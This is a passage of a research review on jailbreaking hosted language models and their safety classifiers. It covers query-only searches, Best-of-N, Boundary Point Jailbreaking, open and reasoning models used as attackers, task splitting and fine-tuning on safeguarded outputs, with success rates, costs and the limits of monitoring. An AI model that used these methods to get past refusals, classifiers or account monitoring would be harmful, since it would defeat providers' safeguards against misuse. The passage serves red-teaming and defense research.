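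The same method worked on a hosted version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. With an open 7-billion-parameter model as the guide, it got the hosted model to produce 79.6% of 574 target sentences, for no more than 10 cents each. The starting prompt had produced 28% of them before any search. The guide helped by narrowing down the candidates before the attacker paid for queries. A jailbreak built on the guide alone would have been worthless, because the guide had never been trained to refuse requests.

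Hayase and colleagues then ran the attack without a surrogate. In a test on Vicuna, their query-only search still beat the original GCG by about 30%, although GCG used the target's own gradients. Their improved version of GCG, which also used gradients, needed about half as many queries as the original. Doing without gradients therefore raised the number of queries by roughly 50%, a modest increase when queries are cheap and nobody is monitoring them.

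They also attacked OpenAI's content moderation service, which scores text for several kinds of harm, without a surrogate. One suffix, developed on 20 harmful sentences, got 99.2% of 554 others past the service. About a third of the full set would have passed without a suffix. The search took 2,000 requests, each of which could carry 32 texts. An attack program can use scores like these to measure how close a text is to being accepted, which it can't do with a plain "blocked" response.

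### Best-of-N: repetition without learning

A program can also keep trying random variations of a request without learning from the target's replies. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), a program repeatedly sent each request with random changes, such as odd capital letters and scrambled characters, until a judge found a harmful answer.

An automated attack that only queried the target, with up to 10,000 tries on each of 159 requests, succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once in plain words worked 0.6% of the time on Claude and never on Gemini. A hundred tries were enough for 41% of requests to Claude and 50% to GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. The researchers checked the apparent successes by hand, and they had switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, as an attacker would.

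With 500 tries, Best-of-N's random changes to the prompt gave at least 3.5 times the success rate of resending the request unchanged. But a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. Best-of-N also has to start over for each new request, so it does not produce a universal jailbreak.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate (ASR) to a power law in the number of tries *N*:

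−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Claude's rates at 100 and 10,000 tries imply that *b* is about 0.28. If the law continued to hold, a million tries would bring the rate to about 93%. That is a risky extrapolation, because *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow a clean power law.

Best-of-N has performed surprisingly well compared with more elaborate methods. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks the same budget of queries to the target. On a small Llama model, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after 5 queries per request (60.5% to 43.5%), but a lower one after 100 (91.5% to 96.0%). On GPT-4o, Best-of-N reached only 54.5% after 100 queries, while TAP reached 85.0%. Eight handwritten templates, each tried once, reached 89.0%.

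He and colleagues then combined the most successful low-effort techniques and added an attacker model to reword the request. Their attack succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 queries. An attacker can therefore get past a recent model's refusal training in very few attempts, at least on standard test requests. Those requests cover many kinds of wrongdoing, most of them unrelated to the biological misuse that OpenAI's strictest classifiers are meant to catch.

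### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

The most important query-only experiment so far targeted those classifiers. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI safeguards, attacked two systems in November 2025. One was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse, and the other was the classifier that screened inputs to GPT-5 for the same purpose. People had already spent about 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system and had found only one universal jailbreak.

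The program searched for a prefix that would stop the classifier from blocking any harmful question placed after it. It saw only whether each attempt was blocked, without scores or probabilities. It began with targets easy enough for some attempts to pass and made them harder as the prefix improved. At each stage it concentrated on borderline cases, where some candidate prefixes got past the classifier and others did not. In terms of the formula above, this keeps *p* away from zero, so the program gets useful information from each query.

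| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score with no attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 tries per question, averaged | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure the share of required technical details that an answer contained, so 25.5% does not mean that a quarter of the attempts worked. The averages with the attack exclude empty responses, where the classifier blocked the attempt or the model refused. Including them would lower the averages. Simple follow-up prompting raised the average for Anthropic's system to 68% and the best-of-50 figure to 80.4%. The two companies' systems faced different sets of questions, so the table does not reliably show which was stronger.

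None of the test questions were used to develop the attack. In a separate test on a simple classifier, built by prompting GPT-4.1 nano, a prefix developed on a single question worked on more and more unrelated questions as the search went on. Davies and colleagues saw similar generalization on the two commercial systems and do not fully understand why it happens. This generalization makes the attack much cheaper, because an attacker can pay for one search and reuse the result.

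The baselines were also tested on the simple classifier. Random prefixes, a variant of Best-of-N, made no progress. Using gradually harder targets without focusing on borderline cases succeeded, but took about five times as long on average as the full method. The full method needed 25,000 to 30,000 queries on this classifier and more than 20 times as many on the commercial ones.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later reproduced the attack in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, obtaining 135 prefixes from one run against the company's deployed classifiers. Across three Claude models, the prefixes got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest classifier. The models lost less than 5% of their accuracy on science questions, so an attacker using the prefixes gets nearly the full ability of the hosted model. Elaborate ciphers got 52% to 92% of prompts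 through but reduced the models' accuracy by about a third.

### What the $330 leaves out

The query bill is a small part of the attack's total cost, because Davies and colleagues also spent months developing the method. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. AISI has withheld the code, the prefixes and some details of the algorithm. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist attackers with less skill, time and money. But the labor is largely a one-time expense, and anyone who obtained working code could skip most of it.

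AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans. The search depends on borderline cases, so it will inevitably be blocked constantly, and the flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half of the 660,000 queries raised a flag, the provider closed an account after 100 flags, and a replacement cost $5. The attacker would go through 3,300 accounts and spend $16,500 on them, 50 times the query bill. A provider that linked the accounts could stop the search altogether. Davies and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, across batches of queries, but *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that existing versions probably catch attacks only after they have happened.

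Finally, the complete attack was partly manual, because the program attacked only the classifiers. To get past the refusals of Claude and GPT-5 themselves, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that people had found. AISI considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, and the 85% success rate on GPT-5 within 20 queries supports this.

Defenders can also make the feedback less reliable. The method assumes that a classifier gives the same verdict each time it is given the same text, and AISI did not test the method on classifiers whose verdicts vary a lot. Anthropic's preliminary work suggests that switching at random between two similar classifiers may help, even if each is vulnerable alone. Classifiers that use a model's internal activity may also be harder to attack.

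### Is a surrogate necessary?

These experiments show that an attacker does not need a surrogate, even against some of the strongest classifiers in commercial use. Davies and colleagues knew of no attack developed on a surrogate that had produced a universal jailbreak against either system, but their program did so with one bit of feedback per query. On this evidence, an attacker who could query freely would gain little from an open model's gradients.

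A surrogate might still be worth having for attackers who cannot query freely, which is most of them. If each flag carries a cost, a surrogate that filtered out bad candidates in private would save much more than the price of the queries. In the invented example, cutting the queries by a third would save about $5,600. Hayase and colleagues describe the extra queries needed without a surrogate as a moderate increase, but their targets revealed probabilities or scores. No one has shown that a surrogate saves anything when the target reveals only one bit. The surrogate would have to resemble the hosted classifier closely enough to predict which borderline cases get blocked, and providers do not publish the classifiers they use.

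Attackers could also use an open model to develop the algorithm itself. AISI's simple classifier was only a small hosted model given a set of instructions. An open model could replace it, and then no provider would see the months of trial and error. The final search would still have to run on the real classifier, where the company that operates it could see the queries.

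## Experiments with open models as writers of jailbreak prompts

An attacker model usually writes the prompts in automated attacks that use readable text, and researchers often choose an open model for this. Hosted models can also write these prompts, so how much open models add depends on how often hosted models refuse and how well they write attacks.

### The loop of attacker, target and judge

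Many of these attacks derive from PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023. The attacker model starts with a harmful request and some examples of persuasive tactics. It then revises its prompt repeatedly, using its earlier prompts, the target's replies and a judge model's scores. The target receives each prompt separately, with no record of the attempts it has already refused.

A chain of revisions can get stuck on a bad idea. PAIR therefore runs several independent chains, while TAP, which Mehrotra and colleagues introduced later in 2023, builds only on the best attempts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used a version of TAP that starts with seven prompts. It keeps the two with the best-scoring replies, writes three new prompts from each and repeats this until it has made 25 attempts. The paper's version of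 PAIR also makes 25 attempts, in five chains of five.

Panfilov and colleagues also tried different judges with the same attacker model. The choice of judge barely affected whether any of the 25 attempts worked. Stronger judges were better at picking the best prompt, which matters to someone who practices on one model and wants to send only one prompt to another.

### Attackers that refuse to attack

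Refusal training can also stop a model from writing attacks. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to attack other models to achieve 100 harmful goals. It produced usable attacks for only 16% to 21% of the goals, depending on the target model, and most of those attacks were weak. Of the models they tried, only Alibaba's Qwen-3 family complied across the full range of goals.

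Panfilov and colleagues trained the refusals out of 22 open models, using about 1,500 harmful examples and a single machine with eight data-center processors. At first, some of the altered models answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt to get the answer from the target model. Further training on ordinary instructions reduced this problem. The altered models lost little general ability, as their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of subjects from physics to law, changed by no more than 4 percentage points.

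A customer of a hosted model usually cannot retrain it this way and has to talk it into cooperating. That can be surprisingly easy.

### Four reasoning models against nine targets

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested four unmodified reasoning models as attackers. Reasoning models work through a problem in a scratchpad before they reply. Each attacker received standing instructions that contained a harmful goal, advice on handling refusals and suggested persuasive tactics. It then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets about each of 70 requests, totalling 25,200 messages across the four attackers. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could begin with harmless questions and escalate.

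Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with instructions to reserve a 5 for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and their average scores agreed closely with the judges'.

| Attacker model | Weights | Requests that drew a 5 (of 70) | Average score of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 63 (90%) | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | Closed | 61 (87%) | 2.19 |
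| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 50 (71%) | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | Open | 9 (13%) | 0.55 |

A request seems to count as a success in this table if any of the nine targets gave a top-scoring reply in any of the ten turns, which gives each attacker 90 chances per request. The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% uses an even looser standard because it pools all 36 pairings of attacker and target. At that rate, 68 of the 70 requests received the top score of 5 at least once in 360 replies.

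An attacker usually wants an answer from one particular model, and results varied widely by target. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61% and OpenAI's o4-mini to 34%. Claude 4 Sonnet did so for two of the 70 requests (2.86%), even though four attackers had tried.

To check whether the conversations were responsible for these results, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the 70 requests directly to the targets. The replies scored less than 0.5 on average, and even DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring replies to only about 4% of the requests. The conversations clearly helped, but this control exaggerates how much, because each target replied to each request once when asked directly and 40 times when attacked.

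In a second control, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, served as the attacker with the same instructions. Only 4 of 900 replies scored a 5. Hagendorff and colleagues go too far when they conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate. Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model, and its average score was lower than DeepSeek-V3's 0.89. Panfilov and colleagues used ordinary models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 as attackers, and many did well inside PAIR or TAP. Reasoning probably lets a model succeed without that kind of search program.

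The attacker models still needed human help. They did not seem able to succeed when their instructions contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The researchers refined the full instructions through extensive testing, and the models mostly stuck to the tactics those instructions suggested.

In the table, DeepSeek-R1, the best open attacker, succeeded on two more of the 70 requests than Grok 3 Mini, the best closed one. Grok 3 Mini had the higher average score because it kept asking for more detail after a success, while DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop, sometimes because of its own refusal training. Two closed models were effective attackers without fine-tuning, while one of the two open models, Qwen3 235B, was nearly useless. It often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes it misunderstood its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

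An attacker limited to closed models would therefore have lost very little in this experiment. Open weights would help more if a provider tried to stop the attacker. Google or xAI, which makes Grok, could notice harmful goals in a customer's instructions and cut off access, or train the next version to refuse. No provider can do either to a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1, and the copy's owner could also train it not to stop early.

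### GPT-5.5 behind a safety prompt

Most of those targets are now old. Rahman and colleagues tested a newer one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters as attackers. They gave every target a safety prompt, standing instructions about what to refuse. Their attack program, ATTCK-R, keeps notes on the conversation's progress and saves successful tactics to reuse on later requests. If a conversation fails, the program returns to a promising earlier point instead of starting over. Each request gets up to eight turns and three retries.

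The researchers compared it with GALA, an earlier program of the same type, on two standard sets of harmful requests.

| Attack on GPT-5.5 | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GALA, no safety prompt | 79% | 86% |
| GALA, with safety prompt | 55% | 58% |
| ATTCK-R, with safety prompt | 61% | 60% |

Small open models can thus get harmful replies from a much more capable hosted model more than half the time. Across all targets, the attacker with 8 billion parameters succeeded 76% of the time and the one with 0.6 billion succeeded 65%. These attackers belong to the same family as Qwen3 235B, which performed badly in Hagendorff and colleagues' tests, so its failure there may have had more to do with the setup than with its ability.

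The advantage of ATTCK-R over GALA is less certain. On HarmBench it is two points, which is smaller than the 2.5-point margin of error that Rahman and colleagues estimate for their judge. That estimate is based on how well the judge distinguishes violations from harmless replies, but an attack counted as a success only if the judge rated the violation severe. The judge is probably less reliable at rating severity, since human experts also disagree about it. The study also didn't send the requests directly as a control, so some of the successes may come from requests that GPT-5.5 would have answered anyway.

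Hagendorff and colleagues found a similar defense much more effective. They added a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had been escalating toward harm. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only 5 of 900 messages then got a top-scoring reply. But they tried only ten requests, did not adapt the attack to the reminder, and did not measure how often the reminder made the target refuse harmless requests.

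Both defenses are only instructions to the target model. Rahman and colleagues did not test filters that screen inputs and outputs, and they limit their claims accordingly. Their figure of about 60% is evidence about GPT-5.5's refusals, not a success rate against the specialized classifiers that AISI attacked.

### The capability gap

If small open models can already do this, stronger ones might do better. To measure how much better, Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, covering 29 targets. They used PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each, and kept the result of the most successful attack for each pairing.

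They define the capability gap between an attacker and a target as

δ = ln[*a* / (1 − *a*)] − ln[*t* / (1 − *t*)]

where *a* and *t* are the attacker's and the target's scores on MMLU-Pro, written as fractions. The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. The logarithms make a given improvement count for more near the top of the scale, so going from 89% to 99% is a bigger step than going from 20% to 30%.

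For each target, they then fitted a line that relates the gap to the attack success rate (ASR):

ln[ASR / (1 − ASR)] = *k*δ + *b*, or equivalently ASR = 1 / (1 + e^−(*k*δ + *b*))

Here *k* measures how strongly success depends on the gap, and *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable, so a well-guarded target has a low *b*.

For OpenAI's o3, *k* is 1.01 and *b* is 0.73. Suppose o3 scores 85% on MMLU-Pro. The best attacker in the study scored 62%, which makes the gap −1.24 and the predicted success rate 37%. The predicted rate would rise to 52% for an attacker that scored 75% and to 67% for one that matched o3.

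These predictions are rough. The capability gap explained only 29% of the variation in success rates against o3. Every attacker in the study was weaker than o3, so the figures of 52% and 67% are extrapolations. The fit was much better for most open targets.

A target's safety training can matter more than the capability gap between attacker and target. When the two are equally capable, the fitted lines give an attack success rate of 95% against Qwen2.5-32B and 2% against the smallest Llama 2 model. Llama 2 and one early Llama 3 model were so resistant that the researchers treated them as outliers. Some of that resistance had a drawback, since Llama 2 is also known for refusing harmless requests.

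Panfilov and colleagues predict that each more capable open model will make existing hosted models easier to jailbreak, and they advise providers to retest their systems when one appears. But providers also keep releasing more capable models, and if these improve at the same pace as open attackers, the capability gap stays constant and the formula predicts no change. The danger is greatest for hosted models that stay in service long without better safeguards.

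The formula does not include whether the attacker is open, so a closed model with the same score should do equally well if it cooperates, as Grok 3 Mini did. The study used open attackers because their refusals could be removed.

An open model that is as capable as the target can often answer the harmful request itself once its refusals are removed. Jailbreaking is therefore most useful when the target is more capable than the attacking model, but the formula predicts that attacks succeed less often in that case.

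One exception would be a model that is good at persuasion but lacks technical knowledge. Attacker models' success rates correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasive skill may be the reason, but the correlation is weak evidence for this because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others.

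The experiments were cheap. Querying the closed models cost about $2,000 for more than 150 pairings of attacker and target, or at most $13 for each set of 50 requests. The attacker models ran on the researchers' own machine.

### Attackers that learn from their attempts

MMLU-Pro measures general ability, so the formula could badly underestimate a small model trained specifically to attack. Researchers now train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many prompts and becomes more likely to write prompts like those that worked.

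Such training can correct the mistakes that ruined Qwen3 235B's attacks. In an example from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), an untrained Qwen2.5-14B surrounds its prompt with commentary that reveals its purpose, and the target refuses. The paper's training method gives such prompts a low reward. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning made Qwen3-8B a more effective attacker on both the kinds of goals used in training and new ones. *MJ* (2026) applies the same approach to whole conversations, with the aim of training a small attacker once and using it many times.

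*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps training the attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, during the attack. The attacker writes a batch of prompts and sends them to the target. A scoring program gives partial credit for replies that partly comply with the request, and the method adjusts the attacker's weights toward the best prompts before the next batch. It resets the weights for each new request.

The study included an attacker that other researchers had already trained by reinforcement learning, so readers can separate the effects of training before the attack from those of training during it. Every attacker below wrote 120 prompts per request.

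| Target | No attack training | Trained before | Trained during | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 49.0% | 64.5% | 66.0% | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.5% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.0% | 75.5% | 71.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% | 58.5% | 44.0% | 76.5% |

Each kind of training helped against every target, and the two together helped most. With both, a 7-billion-parameter model got harmful answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far more capable model, for three quarters of the requests. When Hu and colleagues included a third attack method, which disguises requests by rewriting them, training during the attack raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%.

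PAIR and TAP did surprisingly badly in the same study. With the untrained attacker, they succeeded on 11% and 14.5% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 49% for 120 independent prompts. By contrast, He et al. had found that TAP worked much better than random variation on GPT-4o. A small attacker model may learn little from reading a record of its failures, in which case changing its weights is a better way to use the feedback.

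However, in tests on Llama-3-8B, changing any one of several design choices in the method lowered the success rate from 66% to between 46% and 56%, close to the 49% achieved without training. The scoring program also used the same classifier that decided which attacks had succeeded, so the attacker could have learned to write attacks that the classifier wrongly counted as successes. A separate judge model ranked the methods in the same order, which reduces this concern.

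The clearest advantage of open weights for writing prompts is that an attacker can keep training the model that writes them. Hu and colleagues state that their method assumes an open-weight attacker model, because it has to change the model's parameters after every batch. This training mainly reduces the number of queries. On Llama-3-8B, an attacker model without it needed about 17 times as many prompts, or roughly 2,000 per request, to reach the same success rate. The researchers do not claim that this ratio holds for other models. If it held even approximately for a hosted model, the provider would have far fewer chances to notice the attack.

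The remaining 120 prompts still go to the target. If a strong safeguard classifier returned only "blocked", the scoring program would have almost nothing to give partial credit for. Hu and colleagues report that their method kept its lead when a filter screened the attacker's prompts, but the only closed model they attacked was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025.

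## Experiments that combine an open model with a closed model that was not jailbroken

An attacker may not need to make a hosted model break its rules, as the attacks described so far do. Many harmful projects consist largely of difficult work that is harmless in itself, which a hosted model will do for anyone. An open model without refusals can do the rest. The attacker can split a task between the two models, or train the open model on the hosted model's permitted answers and then use only the open model.

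### Splitting a task between two models

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) asked whether an attacker can misuse two models together when each seems safe on its own. Their hosted model, Claude 3, was capable but refused malicious requests, while their open models, from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, were usually more compliant but less capable. Claude did the hard, innocent part of each task, and the open model did the easy, malicious part.

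The goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw in 300 tasks and a hacking script in another 130. The table shows the results with Claude 3 Opus, the strongest Claude model at the time. The "alone" columns give the better result from two controls. In one, a single model was asked for the whole task, and in the other, it did both parts itself.

| Task | Partner model | Partner alone | Opus alone | Together |
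|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed program | Llama 2 70B (open) | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed program | Mistral 7B (open) | 24.3% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed program | Mixtral 8x7B (open) | 25.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Flawed program | Claude 3 Haiku (closed) | 3.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Hacking script | Mistral 7B (open) | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B (open) | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
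| Hacking script | Claude 3 Haiku (closed) | 10.8% | 1.5% | 13.1% |

The paper emphasizes the increase from about 3% to 43% with Llama 2 70B, the largest gain on the two coding tasks. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, reached 24% alone and roughly double that with Opus. Mixtral gained only 6 points on the same tasks.

The rows for Claude 3 Haiku are the most useful for estimating marginal uplift, because they show what an attacker could do with two hosted models and no open one. The best open partner beat Haiku by 46 percentage points on flawed programs, mainly because Haiku refused nearly every request, and by 8 points on hacking scripts, which Haiku refused less consistently. However, Claude models were the only hosted partners in these tests, and a hosted model that refused less often might have done as well as Mistral 7B.

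The same approach worked for explicit images. DALL-E 3, a hosted image generator, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open one, each succeeded on at most 12% of requests when used alone. Together they succeeded on 14% to 54%, depending on the type of scene. The researchers labeled the images themselves without knowing which method had produced them.

The coding results are less certain. GPT-4 judged whether the programs would work, and Claude 3 Opus had written the tasks. Jones and colleagues had no version of Opus without refusals, so they could not measure what share of the gap between the open models and an unrestricted Opus the combination closed. They made only weak attempts to jailbreak Claude, so a good jailbreak might have worked better than the combination.

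### A retest with harder questions

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with newer models and added a comparison with jailbreaks, which the 2024 paper lacked. They objected that newer hosted models do not refuse the 2024 paper's example tasks, so an attacker could ask for them directly. Their test used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that Claude refused and small open models usually got wrong. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the open model and allowed each attack up to 12 queries to the hosted model per question.

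| Hosted model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Combined with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Combining models worked much better than jailbreaking on GPT-5, about equally well on the Claude models, and worse on Gemini. Combining seems most useful when the closed model resists jailbreaks well. However, the jailbreaks had little chance to succeed because they were limited to 12 queries and, in some cases, the same small model wrote the prompts. With 20 queries and different requests, the attack by He and colleagues worked on GPT-5 85% of the time.

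The increase from 1.3% to 50.6% also overstates how much GPT-5 helped. Refusals count as wrong answers, but an attacker who guesses on four-option questions will get 25% right. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% when it split up the questions and answered every part itself. GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points to that score.

Larger open models had less to gain. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, while Qwen2.5-72B went from 68% to 78%. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71%, but it had refused many of the questions, so removing its refusals might have produced much of that gain without GPT-5.

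The way Brown and colleagues chose their questions partly explains this. They kept only those on which DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 agreed about the answer, and the first two are open models. Large open models could therefore answer every question, at least when the questions were selected. Qwen3-235B's score may also be inflated because Qwen3's answers were used to set the answer key. The test can measure what a hosted model adds to a small open model, but not what it adds on problems that no open model can solve, where attackers would need it most.

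Gains were smaller on a separate set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the hosted models refused fewer of them in the first place.

### Training an open model on permitted answers

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues asked whether a hosted model's harmless answers can make an open model better at harmful tasks. They took open models that no longer refused requests, fine-tuned them on a hosted model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, and tested them on eight tasks about chemical weapons. Jones worked on both this study and the 2024 one, so the two are not fully independent.

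The researchers report the share of the performance gap that training closed:

share of gap closed = [*m*(*F*) − *m*(*W*)] / [*m*(*S*) − *m*(*W*)]

Here *m* is a model's score, *W* is the open model before training, *F* is the same model after training, and *S* is the stronger hosted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers jailbroke to measure what it could do without refusals. By definition, the untrained open model closes 0% of the gap and a model that matches Claude closes 100%. The paper reports these percentages for the weapons tasks rather than raw scores.

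Training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers closed 38.8% of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B and 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest and smallest gains among four open models. Training on a similar amount of chemistry textbook material, or on answers the open model had written itself, helped little or made the model worse.

The researchers then varied the source of Llama 3.3 70B's training data. They prepared the datasets in different ways, so small differences between these rows mean little.

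| Training data | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main experiment | 38.8% |
| Harmless chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second dataset | 33.7% |
| Harmless biology answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.9% |
| Harmful chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Harmless answers from a Claude system guarded by classifiers | 49.0% |
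| Harmless chemistry answers from Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |

The drop from chemistry to biology suggests that the open model learned some chemistry and did not just imitate Claude's style. Refusals still had some value, since the second harmless dataset was only about two-thirds as effective as the harmful one. (Attackers can also fine-tune an open model directly for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss to estimate its risks.)

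The guarded system was a demonstration version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It initially blocked 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions, so the researchers switched to questions about everyday subjects that involve chemistry. The resulting data worked about as well as data from an unguarded Claude model, which closed 47.2% of the gap. Although the classifiers were already blocking far more than most customers would accept, they gave no measurable protection against this approach.

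Closing 39% of the gap is far from producing a weapon. Kaunismaa and colleagues checked their scoring method on harmless chemical procedures. On a scale from 0 to 8, expert-checked procedures from a journal scored 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scored 2.6 and Llama 3.3 70B's scored 0.8. If the gap was similar on the weapons tasks, training raised Llama from 0.8 to about 1.5. Even a model that closed the whole gap would only match Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose procedures scored well below the expert-checked ones.

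The scores also don't reflect some errors that could make instructions useless. The AI judge agreed 88% of the time with chemical weapons experts about which of two answers was better, but it caught only 51% of the mistakes that the researchers planted. Training did not reliably add knowledge. On one task, the share of answers with a correct overall approach rose from 0% to 11%, but on another it fell from 23% to 0%. The study measured written answers and did not test whether anyone could obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and avoid getting caught.

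A successful jailbreak would give an attacker more capability than training an open model this way. The prefixes from Boundary Point Jailbreaking left Claude with nearly all of its ability, whereas the trained Llama model recovered only part of it. In a conference talk, Kaunismaa and colleagues leave open whether this kind of training works in fields such as biology, which may depend more on specific knowledge.

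### How the gain depends on both models

The closed model can add only what the open model lacks. The open model also needs enough skill to use the help, so a very weak one may gain little. The gain should be largest for an open model that can follow and adapt good work but not produce it, and should disappear as the open model's abilities approach those of the closed model.

The evidence fits this only roughly. In the 2024 study, replacing Claude 3 Haiku with the much stronger Opus raised Llama 2 70B's success on flawed programs from 39.0% to 42.7%, which is within the margin of error. Jones and colleagues also report that more capable open models did better, but the models differed in how often they refused. Llama 2 13B refused about 84% of the time even when it only had to edit Claude's code, while Llama 2 70B almost never did. Much of the difference between them may therefore reflect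 refusals rather than capability. Mixtral is larger than Mistral 7B but benefited less from Opus on these tasks.

The fine-tuning study gives clearer evidence that the hosted model matters. Each new release from Anthropic and OpenAI that the researchers tried produced better training data for the same Llama model. However, the 71.1% for Claude 4 Opus measures progress toward the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not toward Opus itself. The open model can therefore get closer to an older closed model while falling further behind the newest ones.

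The effect of the open model's size is harder to judge. The 70-billion-parameter Llama closed a larger share of its gap than the 8-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model probably started with a larger gap. If that gap was 1.6 times as large, both models improved by the same amount.

A risk assessment of an open model can go out of date after release, because a better hosted model may later provide better data for training the open one.

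### Why filtering single requests cannot solve this

A filter that checks each request on its own cannot block an attacker's chemistry or programming question without also blocking the same question from an honest customer. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a better classifier cannot remove this ambiguity, because the request does not contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

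In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o to split 253 harmful tasks for AI agents into smaller steps. They then showed each step separately to three existing models designed to detect harmful content, which labeled about 97% of the steps benign. GPT-4o is a closed model, so attackers do not necessarily need an open model to split tasks this way.

Looking at a user's whole history makes these attacks somewhat easier to detect. Brown and colleagues scored detectors by how often they ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. A standard detector scored 60% on the individual questions from split tasks and 71% on jailbreak prompts. After training on examples of the attack, it scored 76% on the split questions. A larger model that reviewed the most suspicious questions in each user's history scored 86%. But when the researchers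 set a history-based monitor to catch 90% of attackers, fewer than one in five of its flags were correct.

This kind of monitoring also assumes the provider can tell which requests belong together. Sun and colleagues show that if attackers can keep using identities the provider cannot link, the provider needs other evidence or controls, such as reliable identity checks, to stop them without turning away many honest users.

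Fine-tuning is harder still to detect from content, even with a complete history, because a set of harmless chemistry answers need not contain the pieces of any weapon. The answers could pass for material for an ordinary chemistry course or a legitimate research project, whereas the questions in a split task are at least pieces of one harmful project.

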